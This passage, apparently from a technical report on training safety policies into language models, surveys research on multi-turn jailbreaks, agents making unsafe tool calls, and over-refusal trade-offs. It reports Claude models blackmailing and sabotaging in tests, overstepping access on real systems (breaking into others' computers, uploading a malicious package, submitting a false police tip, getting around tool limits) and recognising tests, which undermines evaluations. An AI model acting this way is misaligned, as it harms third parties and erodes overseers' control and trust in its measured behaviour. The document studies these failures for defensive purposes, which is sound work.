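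If the user had opened by explaining that she works at the school and needs a model answer for her class to mark, the same last message would be permitted. A prompt set of single questions can't teach a student model to distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the earlier messages.

Refusing at the last turn is also harder because the tutor's context already contains several helpful answers about the same essay. A model distilled on single questions has not been trained to stop helping partway through a conversation.

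### What a single-turn loss leaves open

In a conversation, the model answers from a history $h_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)$ of user messages $u$ and its own answers $a$. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove that two models with the same single-turn training loss can differ by as many as $T$ unsafe answers over $T$ turns. They also derive an upper limit on the expected number of unsafe answers:

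$$R_T \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L.$$

Here $B$ is the total risk that the original model would pose in the same conversations, and $\rho$ is the share of that risk in situations whose harmful intent matches a training prompt. Training lowers the risk on those prompts by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much of this reduction fails to carry over to the conversation. $L$ is any risk that training adds elsewhere. If $\rho = 0.6$ and $e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} = 0.1$, the limit is 46% of $B$, plus $L$. Perfect suppression on the training prompts would lower it only to 40% of $B$, plus $L$, because 40% of the original risk has no matching prompt.

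In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who wouldn't give up. The share of safe answers was 85–100% at the first answer, 38–61% by the sixth, and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

The simulated user's messages became milder over the same period, so the decline probably came partly from the conversation history, not just the latest message. But a mild message can still serve a harmful aim, and the conversations continued after the first unsafe answer, so that answer could affect dozens of later turns. The test used only two requests and one automated judge, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact rates.

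### Training on conversations

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built one of the early multi-turn safety datasets, SafeMTData. They turned 600 harmful instructions into 1,680 conversations that approach the harmful subject through related people and things. They then used a judge model to find the first harmful answer in each conversation and put a refusal there.

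Ordinary fine-tuning on this set of conversations lowered the success rate of the researchers' own attack on Llama 3 8B from 78% to 32%. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful text, lowered it to 28% with single-turn data and 16.5% with the conversations. The conversations helped, but the training method mattered too, since circuit breaking on single-turn data did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on conversations.

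In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a much larger set, XGuard-Train, with 30,695 conversations averaging about five turns. They fine-tuned two models on general data alone, general data plus SafeMTData, or general data plus about 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations. The table gives, in percent, the success rates of the attack used to build each dataset and the error rates on XSTest. The XSTest errors apparently combine refusals of harmless requests with answers to harmful ones.

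| Model and added data | X-Teaming attack | SafeMTData's attack | XSTest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 80.5 | 44.0 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 79.2 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SafeMTData | 77.4 | 8.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XGuard-Train | 40.9 | 18.2 | 27.8 |

Each dataset works best against the attack that produced it, so testing it against the other attack is fairer. In those tests, both datasets helped Llama considerably and Qwen very little. Rahman and colleagues also report that a more persistent version of X-Teaming, with more plans and more turns, succeeded against the two safety-trained Llama models 93.7% and 52.2% of the time.

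*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn training more directly, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text. One model played the user and a stronger model answered under safety guidelines, so this stage is close to context distillation. The researchers used 12,934 conversations of up to ten turns for supervised training and 2,000 more for reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of test conversations that passed a threshold for average safety and for average helpfulness.

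| Training | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 27.1 |
| Single-turn, supervised | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| Single-turn, with reinforcement learning | 17.1 | 32.4 |
| Multi-turn, supervised | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Multi-turn, with reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 70.2 |

Helpfulness rose along with safety, so the multi-turn students weren't simply refusing more. The test conversations came from the same pipeline as the training data, but the full method also raised safety from 42% to 67% and helpfulness from 18% to 44% on a separate benchmark.

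Hu and colleagues also describe a student whose safety score dropped from 73% on single questions to 27% in conversations. Part of any such drop occurs because a conversation has more turns in which the model can fail. A model that passes each turn with a probability of 73% would pass all six turns of a conversation only 15% of the time, even if the history had no effect on it. Many of the opening turns in the study are harmless, so the expected drop is smaller. Comparing students on the same conversations avoids this problem.

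### How much single-turn data can do

*TRACE* is the best evidence that a student can become safer in conversations without being trained on them. Li, Li and colleagues used 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. Their loss gives more weight to the words in the safe answer that lead up to a refusal. In the harmful answer, it targets selected words and their likely substitutes. Seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 27% of the time on average after this training, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests.

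The student also refused 17.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 5.5% for the original model. A gentler setting gave 12.2% over-refusal and 31% attack success. An older method with nearly the same over-refusal, 11.8%, left attack success at 59%, so general caution doesn't explain the whole gain. The results tables probably contain a copying error, because the untrained Llama and a much larger Qwen model have identical rates on all seven attacks. The comparisons above don't use those rows.

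The experiment didn't include a student trained with the same loss on conversations, so it's unclear how much training on conversations would have helped. Multi-turn defenses can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *X-Boundary* (2025) reports a method that defended Llama 3 8B against SafeMTData's attack as well as circuit breaking did, with an average over-refusal rate 20% lower.

### Drift without an attacker

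Conversations can also go wrong when the user isn't trying to make the model misbehave. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes simulated conversations of up to 15 turns between Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 playing the user, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The researchers tracked how far Qwen's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character. The shift was small in coding and writing conversations but much larger when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing AI self-awareness. This measure of internal activity doesn't show how often the answers became unsafe.

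*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 449 sessions designed for older adults' care, in 160 of which the assistant drifted from its function, boundaries or process. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. During memory check-ins, it peaked at 30% about three quarters of the way through. A test that sampled only opening turns would have missed most of the drift, though much of it was probably harmless.

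The laboratories' own figures mostly concern suicide and self-harm. In this area, *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) argues, harm often builds up gradually, while tests check for obvious danger. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long interactions, according to AllMind. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later training that teaches ChatGPT to connect an ambiguous request with earlier signs of distress. On difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

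OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so these percentages don't show whether the problem was large or small. OpenAI also gave the model short notes about safety concerns from earlier conversations, and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the notes and those written without them. That is reassuring, but a preference test could easily miss a rare unnecessary refusal.

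Anthropic reports absolute rates for its multi-turn tests on the same subject. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Both over-refusing and over-sharing count as mistakes. Neither company's figures isolate the effect of adding conversations to the training set. There is even less evidence on drift under other clauses, such as privacy.

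### Who plays the user

A language model usually has to play the user, because people can't write thousands of conversations that adapt to each new student. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) requires simulators to sound natural and stick to their assigned aim. The paper starts from a model trained on real conversations and uses reinforcement learning to reward both qualities. If the simulator drifts from its aim, the student will look safe, and if it states its aim outright, the student will learn to rely on explicit statements of intent.

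For the privacy clause, the developer could give each simulated user a private aim, a reason for it and a way of talking. About half should have permitted aims, such as organizing a school reunion and writing to an old classmate through the alumni office. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) devoted 40% of its data to health and financial advice with no refusals. Its method lowered attack success on a Qwen model from 49% to 28% and kept the highest helpfulness of the methods compared.

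### Whose answers fill the history

If the teacher writes every answer, the conversation histories won't contain the student's own mistakes. This is the compounding problem described in the section on on-policy training, but across whole turns. XGuard-Train includes histories with mistakes, but they come from GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek and may differ from the student's.

The results from *SaFeR-Steer* suggest training the student first on a stronger model's answers, then on conversations with a simulated user that adapts to the student's answers. Without the first stage, the final safety score fell from 55.5% to 24.5%. With a simulated user that didn't adapt, it fell from the same 55.5% to 51.1%.

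A simple way to apply this in context distillation is to let the student talk to the simulated user without the policy, stop at a chosen turn, and have the teacher answer that turn with the policy and the full conversation history in its context. The loss should cover only the teacher's answer, because training on the student's earlier answers would reinforce any mistakes in them.

### Where to put the decisive turn

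Ren and colleagues' rule of refusing at the turn where harm first appears is a sensible default, but it depends on the judge finding that turn. *MUSE* (2025) also trains on risky intermediate turns, and *MTSA* (2025) takes an answer's later consequences in the conversation into account when rewarding it. Both could help when the best moment to act comes before any single answer breaks the policy. For example, the tutor could ask after the second sample paragraph whether the essay is for a grade.

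The decisive turn should come at different points in different conversations, and the set also needs permitted conversations of the same lengths. Otherwise the student can learn to refuse based on the turn number, for example at the fifth turn if the decisive turn always comes there. Some conversations should continue after the refusal with a harmless question, to check that the student goes back to helping. The three training sets above average only five or six turns, so they offer little evidence about how the student will behave at the thirtieth.

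Pairs of conversations that end with the same message are especially useful, such as one in which a pupil asks the tutor to join the paragraphs and one in which a member of staff does. The developer can also send the last message alone, after the history that gives it its meaning, and after an unrelated chat of the same length. If the student model fails in both long versions, it may be applying its policy less reliably in long contexts. If it fails only with the relevant history, the prompt set probably needs more conversations of that kind.

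### How to score a whole conversation

The judge needs the policy and the full history as well as the latest answer. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model that takes these inputs and returns a safety label and a score from 0 to 1. Scoring answers one at a time would still miss an essay written across several answers, so the judge should also check whether the answers together provide something a policy clause forbids.

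An average over turns can hide a serious failure. Hu and colleagues therefore combine the worst turn with the average when they train:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

If nine answers score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined score is 0.45. Leaving out this combined score lowered the final safety rate from 55.5% to 51.1%.

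For testing, the turn of the first failure is more informative than a score. If $d_i$ conversations fail for the first time at turn $i$, out of $n_i$ that have reached it without a failure, the estimated share still safe after turn $t$ is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Suppose 5 of 100 conversations fail at turn 3, 10 others end safely before turn 6, and 17 of the remaining 85 fail at turn 6. The estimated share of conversations that would get through turn 6 without a failure is $0.95 \times 0.80 = 76\%$. Counting the 10 short conversations as successes would give 78%, and the error grows as more users leave early. The developer should draw a second curve for permitted conversations, treating the first unnecessary refusal as the failure.

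## Testing on agents that use tools

A model becomes an agent when it can act through tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. After reading a task, it calls a tool and reads the result, and it repeats these two steps until it treats the task as complete. A policy written and distilled for chat can fail to cover much of what happens in that loop.

Suppose a charity asks an agent to print address labels for thank-you letters to 300 donors. The agent opens the list and finds that 14 donors have no address. It has a web search tool, and people-search sites would probably supply the missing addresses within minutes. Nobody has asked where a private individual lives, so there is no request to refuse, and the job will be unfinished if the agent doesn't look the addresses up. If it does, its output is a few searches and 14 filled cells, with no sentence for a judge to read.

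In chat, the privacy clause is usually enough to establish that the model should decline. It doesn't settle whether an agent printing address labels for a charity's donors may copy a missing address from an old email in the charity's mailbox, or write to the donors and ask. It also doesn't settle whether the agent should stop at the first missing address or print the 286 labels it can and list the rest. A version for agents would need to cover which records the agent may open, whose permission counts and what to do when it can't finish. Without these rules, the student learns whatever the teacher happened to do.

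### The same request with and without tools

AgentHarm and BrowserART, two sets of tests from 2024, gave early signs that refusals in chat don't reliably carry over to agents. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) write in *Mind the GAP* that models tested on AgentHarm were surprisingly willing to carry out harmful tasks, and sometimes refused only after running several tools. In BrowserART, a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat. But people had reworded the prompts for the agent, so tools weren't the only difference.

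Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more closely in five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and versions that used tools. In the tool versions, a fixed program checked whether the model had made a forbidden call, such as one that requested protected data or left out a required authorization. The first column of the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused in chat. The other columns give the percentage of those refused requests that still led to an unsafe call under ordinary tool prompts.

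| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all system prompts | Unsafe call, neutral system prompt | Unsafe call, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

These percentages leave out the requests that a model answered in chat. The overall rates imply that Qwen made unsafe calls on about 62% of those requests, compared with 52% of the ones it refused, so its refusals in chat were a weak predictor of what it would do with tools. For Llama the figures are about 48% and 23%, so its refusals were a much better predictor. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

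The last column matters for distillation because a teacher also relies on text in its context. A teacher that still makes unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it refuses in chat would pass many of those calls on to the student. The reminders were short and general, so a detailed policy might work better, but a developer would have to test the teacher with tools to find out.

Unlike the chat prompts, the tool prompts also named particular tools, so part of the gap could come from wording. Cartagena and Teixeira checked this in six of the leading models in February 2026. They made the same requests with and without naming the tools, and only GPT-5.2's behavior changed significantly, by 10 percentage points.

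Cartagena and Teixeira scored each model's words and tool calls in the same run. Most of the scenarios used jailbreak techniques. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Adding a safety instruction raised these figures to 95% for Claude and 38% to 73% for the others. Claude's lead came mostly from making no tool calls at all, which happened in 74% of its runs. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as tool avoidance rather than better alignment. That seems too harsh, since making no tool calls is a good response to a harmful request. It would be a fault only if the model also avoided tools on permitted tasks.

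In some runs, the agent refused in its final message after already breaking the rule with its tool calls. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's text refusals came in runs with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. But in four of the six subject areas, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so an agent that opened a record, realized what it was and declined to pass it on would count as a failure. That is the right result only if the policy forbids reading the record and not just disclosing it, a distinction many chat policies don't need to make.

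*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger contrast, with a violation rate of zero without tools and up to 85% with them. The zero is partly a result of how the comparison is set up, since a chatbot without tools can't carry out a forbidden operation.

Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along the refusal direction described in the section on languages. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. The refusal learned in chat therefore seems to weaken when a model acts as an agent. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools.

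### Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in the email test described earlier:

- The safety training might have rewarded such behavior by accident.
- Training for other abilities might have generalized badly.
- The safety training might have had gaps, leaving the model to fall back on what it expected an AI to do from its pretraining text.

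They believe the third is largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without agentic tool use, and this training had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

Two results fit the explanation that the behavior comes partly from expectations about AIs. As mentioned earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, which suggests that its safety training applied more to the Claude character than to AI agents in general. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, which should change those expectations, also made it behave better in the tests, with no change to the later chat training.

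The evidence against the other two explanations comes from the experiment with four versions of a small Claude model. More reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks improved all of them, including the version that had read no documents. If those tasks had been rewarding bad behavior, more of them should have made the models worse, so the result counts against the first explanation, at least for the tasks used. The experiment hardly tests the second, because the run didn't include the tasks that teach coding and other abilities. Better documents might also offset bad habits from any source, so their success doesn't prove what caused the problem. The gap in safety training is the best-supported explanation for Claude 4, but I don't think the experiments rule out a contribution from the rest of its training.

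### Adding tools that nobody needs

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether they could narrow the gap without writing new requests. They trained a version of the model behind Claude Sonnet 4, from before its reinforcement learning, on several mixtures of safety tasks. The basic tasks covered many topics but had much the same format, with a harmful request or jailbreak attempt in the user's message and a short system prompt or none.

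For the other mixtures, the researchers left the user's message unchanged and varied what surrounded it. They added tool definitions, which describe the tools a model can call, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping with the request might be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the tasks were still conversations rather than agent work.

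Models that trained partly on these altered tasks improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" in their results, although their introduction describes a substantial reduction. They give no figures for its size, and the result is only about how fast the models improved, so models trained on the basic mixture might eventually have caught up. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so a developer would need four mixtures to separate their effects: tools only, system prompts only, both and neither.

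Even a small effect is informative here, because the harmful requests were the same in both sets. The two sets would have had identical coverage if prompts were counted by clause or topic, yet one prepared the model better for agent work. The presence of tools should therefore be a separate factor in the grid of clauses and formats, even when the right answer doesn't use them.

A plausible reason is that a model can learn to associate tools with completing the request if every training example with tools is a coding or research task it should complete, and every refusal comes from plain chat. The student models in Snell and colleagues' index experiment made a similar mistake when they recognized each task by its type of text. Adding tool definitions to half of the privacy prompts, both forbidden and permitted, would break that association with little extra work.

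However, training data can help without resembling agent work. Kutasov and colleagues also got large improvements from chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. When the prompts don't cover a format, better reasoning in the answers can apparently make up for some of the gap.

### Incidents on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

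In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company that had nearly the same name. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw.

| Evidence added | Reruns in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
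| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none. The model rarely raised the question of permission itself, and its reasoning considered ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns. A clause against helping people break into computers wouldn't have settled the matter, because breaking into a computer was the assigned task. Opus 4.7 lacked a habit of checking which computers it had permission to attack.

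In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and measured it in two versions of Mythos 5 that had branched off midway through reinforcement learning. One version trained with more alignment tasks, including ordinary tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, on which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at the branching point, 2.8 in the version with more alignment tasks and 4.1 in the released version. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to remove such tasks from the released version's training. That training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, which may account for part of the difference.

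This is fairly good evidence that missing training tasks made the behavior worse. Anthropic also suggests that, because so many of its training tasks are simulations, models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. But it found no single root cause. For a related behavior, in which models leave the restricted environment they are supposed to work in, it suspects that the main cause was flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating. Adding safety prompts wouldn't correct flaws in existing tasks.

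Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less severe cases. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around limits on data and on one of its own tools. The form was for sending a police department tips about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not mention other forms, and the model submitted an invented tip, which the police system flagged as spam.

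That incident shows the weakness of a list of forbidden actions, but it's poor evidence of a gap in training. Haiku 4.5 was surely trained on enough text about police work to recognize that a false tip does harm. Nobody has shown which training examples would have led it to apply that knowledge while filling in forms.

### Training on whole agent runs

The direct remedy would be to distill the policy on agent tasks. No published study seems to put a written policy in a teacher's context, record the teacher's runs with tools, and train a student on those runs without the policy. The closest is probably *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan et al., 2026), which trains a model to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. The training rewards the better of two complete runs, so it can account for harm that builds up over several steps, but the model learns from these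 comparisons instead of from a policy.

The distillation loss carries over with one change. Let $a_t$ be the agent's $t$-th output, including any tool call, $o_t$ the result that the tool returns, and $h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ everything the agent has seen by then. The student's loss over a run of $T$ steps is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(a_t \mid c, h_t) \,\|\, p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

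The sum leaves out the tool results $o_t$ because the student shouldn't learn to predict what a database will return. As with long conversations, the student should begin some runs itself, in a simulated environment, and the teacher should take over partway, so that the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. An agent has many chances to make mistakes, since a run can be long. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely lasted more than 2,000 actions.

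*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no such training can work, because whether an action is harmful depends on whether it exceeds the authority the user granted, and the model's input doesn't contain that information. Safety would then have to come from limits outside the model that restrict an agent to the access its task requires.

The Opus 4.7 reruns suggest that this goes too far. When the text contained a prohibition, the model usually respected it, so a developer could presumably train it to look for one. If the text doesn't cover a case, training can still teach the agent to ask or stop, but it can't teach the agent what the answer would have been. Those cases require external limits. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points with a neutral system prompt, but had no detectable effect on how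 often the models attempted such calls.

### Building an agent test

A useful test starts from one clause and moves it from chat to agent work in stages, so that a failure points to its cause. For the privacy clause and the charity, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Chat | A request for a donor's home address, with no tools |
| Unneeded tools | The same request, with calendar and calculator tools |
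| Usable tools | The same request, with a people-search tool |
| Discovered choice | The label task, with a people-search tool and 14 blank addresses |

If failures appear at the second stage, the student is probably reacting to the format, and adding tool definitions to the prompt set may be enough to fix this. If failures jump at the third stage, that suggests the student declines to give an address but not to look one up. If it fails only at the last stage, it probably doesn't notice that the clause applies, and it needs training tasks in which nobody states the problem. Each stage also needs a version in which the task is permitted, such as one where the missing addresses are in the charity's own records.

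The score should be based on the tool calls and the final state of the files, and the agent's closing message should be scored separately. The score must also include the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, because an agent that never calls a tool will pass every test of forbidden calls. The study of tool affordance distinguishes calls that a safeguard blocked from calls that changed something. A blocked call does no damage, but it is still a failure by the student.

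Tests also need to give the agent a working way to decline, because otherwise testers can't tell whether an agent that continues was unwilling or unable to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to do so failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but eventually broke into a system that belonged to someone else.

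Another problem with simulated tests is that an agent may correctly conclude that nothing in them is real. When Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of those runs, the model appeared to believe that the situation was at least partly fake. The newer models might behave better on real systems, but Mythos 5 had also believed that the real internet was at least partly fake. A developer can make the files and messages more realistic, and should also test whether a student that describes the environment as simulated still respects the policy.

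## Repairing a failure with similar or different prompts

Suppose a user in Brazil reports that the student completed an address script. Writing a few hundred address scripts in Portuguese and training the student again will help only if it failed because it lacked such prompts, and there are at least four other possible causes.

### Finding the cause

The developer should first run the failed request through the student about twenty times, because a single bad answer doesn't give a failure rate to compare with the rate after the repair. The following checks then help find the cause.

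| Possible cause | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous policy | Several people read the clause separately and disagree about the right answer | Reword the clause and regenerate its answers |
| Bad teacher answer | The teacher, with the policy in its context, gets some of ten attempts wrong | Improve the teacher's instruction or rewrite its answers |
| Dropped prompt | The log shows similar prompts that the filter removed | Recover them with corrected answers |
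| Missing clause | The student also fails on a plain English question, and few prompts test the clause | Add prompts for the clause on both sides of its boundary |
| Missing format | The student passes the plain question but fails on code or Portuguese, and the set has no such combination | Add that combination |

It makes sense to check the policy before adding prompts, because extra prompts can't fix a badly worded clause, and rewording a clause can change the right answer to every prompt that tests it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic on a customer-service test in which the policy ruled out a modification and the model found an indirect route to it. When Anthropic stated more explicitly that the policy was meant to block every route, the model stopped doing this.

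A failure can also have two causes at once. If the set already contains suitable prompts with good answers, the developer should look at the training method instead.

### Ten thousand honeypots

The email agents described earlier seemed to fail because their format was missing from Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats. Kutasov and colleagues therefore first had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots with the same structure as the tests, such as a chance to sabotage a competing AI's work. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge model confirmed that the AI had resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

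Every transcript showed the right decision in a situation much like the test, yet misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even worse. The researchers think this model was poor at recognizing appropriate behavior in such scenarios.

They then kept the same kind of prompt but changed the answers through context distillation. They added a one-paragraph policy to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, then deleted the policy before training. With the best version, the model was instructed to admit uncertainty, be open about what it was doing and stay within established rules. If it found a rule unjust, it should argue for changing the rule but leave the decision to humans. Training on these answers cut misaligned actions to about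 3%.

Two transcripts published by Kutasov and colleagues show how the answers differed. Without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers considers sabotaging a rival but declines because this would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. With the instruction, an AI in another scenario refuses to falsify performance data. It explains that this would be deception, says the metric used to judge it is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels. Both AIs make the right decision, but the second gives much fuller reasons.

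### Advice for people with dilemmas

The researchers' best data looked much less like the tests. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user has the ethical dilemma, and the AI only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that attacks move faster than people can authorize a response. Automated defenses are allowed to affect at most 10% of the network without approval, and he wants to know how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number because the decision belongs with the operations teams, the leadership and perhaps regulators. It suggests letting reversible measures run automatically while people approve the riskier ones, and asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers.

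Kutasov and colleagues generated this data in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. For each section, Claude invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the system prompt and the user's message.
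4. Claude reviewed the draft and rewrote it, for example to remove users who introduce themselves by name or give more background than a real person would.
5. Claude answered, with an extra instruction in its context to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The table compares the results of training Claude Sonnet 4 on each kind of data.

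| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None of this data | 22% |
| Honeypots, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots with the added instruction, about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypots with the added instruction, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4, rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6, rewriting the answers | 19% |

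The advice data matched the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 as many tokens. The model trained on the advice data also did better than the honeypot models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment audit, which covers a much broader range of behavior.

### Answers can matter more than prompts

When the researchers left out step 6, the model trained on similar prompts with worse answers, and nearly all of the improvement disappeared. Any coverage score computed only from the prompts would have been about the same for the two datasets. Similarly, in the honeypot results, better answers to the same kind of prompt cut the rate from 15% to about 3%. Leaving out the prompt rewriting made no difference larger than the error bars.

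Step 5 on its own is ordinary context distillation, and it wasn't enough in this experiment. The same model could write a much better answer when it had a draft to correct and the constitution to check it against. If a developer's student models keep failing in a well-covered cell, a rewriting pass is probably a better first experiment than adding another thousand prompts.

The experiment doesn't show that the choice of prompts is unimportant. Before generating the advice data, the researchers told Claude which behavior worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles that bear on it. The prompts differed from the tests in format but covered much the same part of the constitution. Nobody tested whether equally careful answers about unrelated topics, such as copyright and medical privacy, would have reduced blackmail. The step 4 result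 concerns how natural the prompts were, not how many clauses or formats they covered. These figures come from one model on three related tests.

### Training on the test

Training on prompts that resemble a test can lower the measured failure rate without fixing much else. Kutasov and colleagues found that honeypot training didn't reduce misalignment on the held-out parts of the automated audit. They regard blackmail as one symptom of a broader fault, so a repair that works only on honeypots leaves most of the fault in place and makes it harder to detect.

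Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the same tests without training on anything like them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, it trained instead on requests from users for whom an unethical solution would be convenient. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

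A model can also learn to recognize when it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during evaluations that it was probably being tested, and it behaved moderately worse when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that belief. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the training data it suspected of encouraging such remarks. An early version of Opus 4.5 made them less often, but by the end of training the rate had returned to about Sonnet 4.5's. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* points out that Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also trained on honeypots, made such remarks more often than Opus 4.5.

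So leaving out the honeypots didn't solve this problem. Anthropic suspects that part of the cause was training Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind a prompt, which may have led it to consider testing as a motive. If so, training a model to reason carefully can also make a test unreliable. Suppressing the model's belief that it was being tested changed Opus 4.5's behavior less than Sonnet 4.5's, though the two experiments weren't identical. Anthropic no longer uses the honeypots as its main evidence about this kind of risk. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

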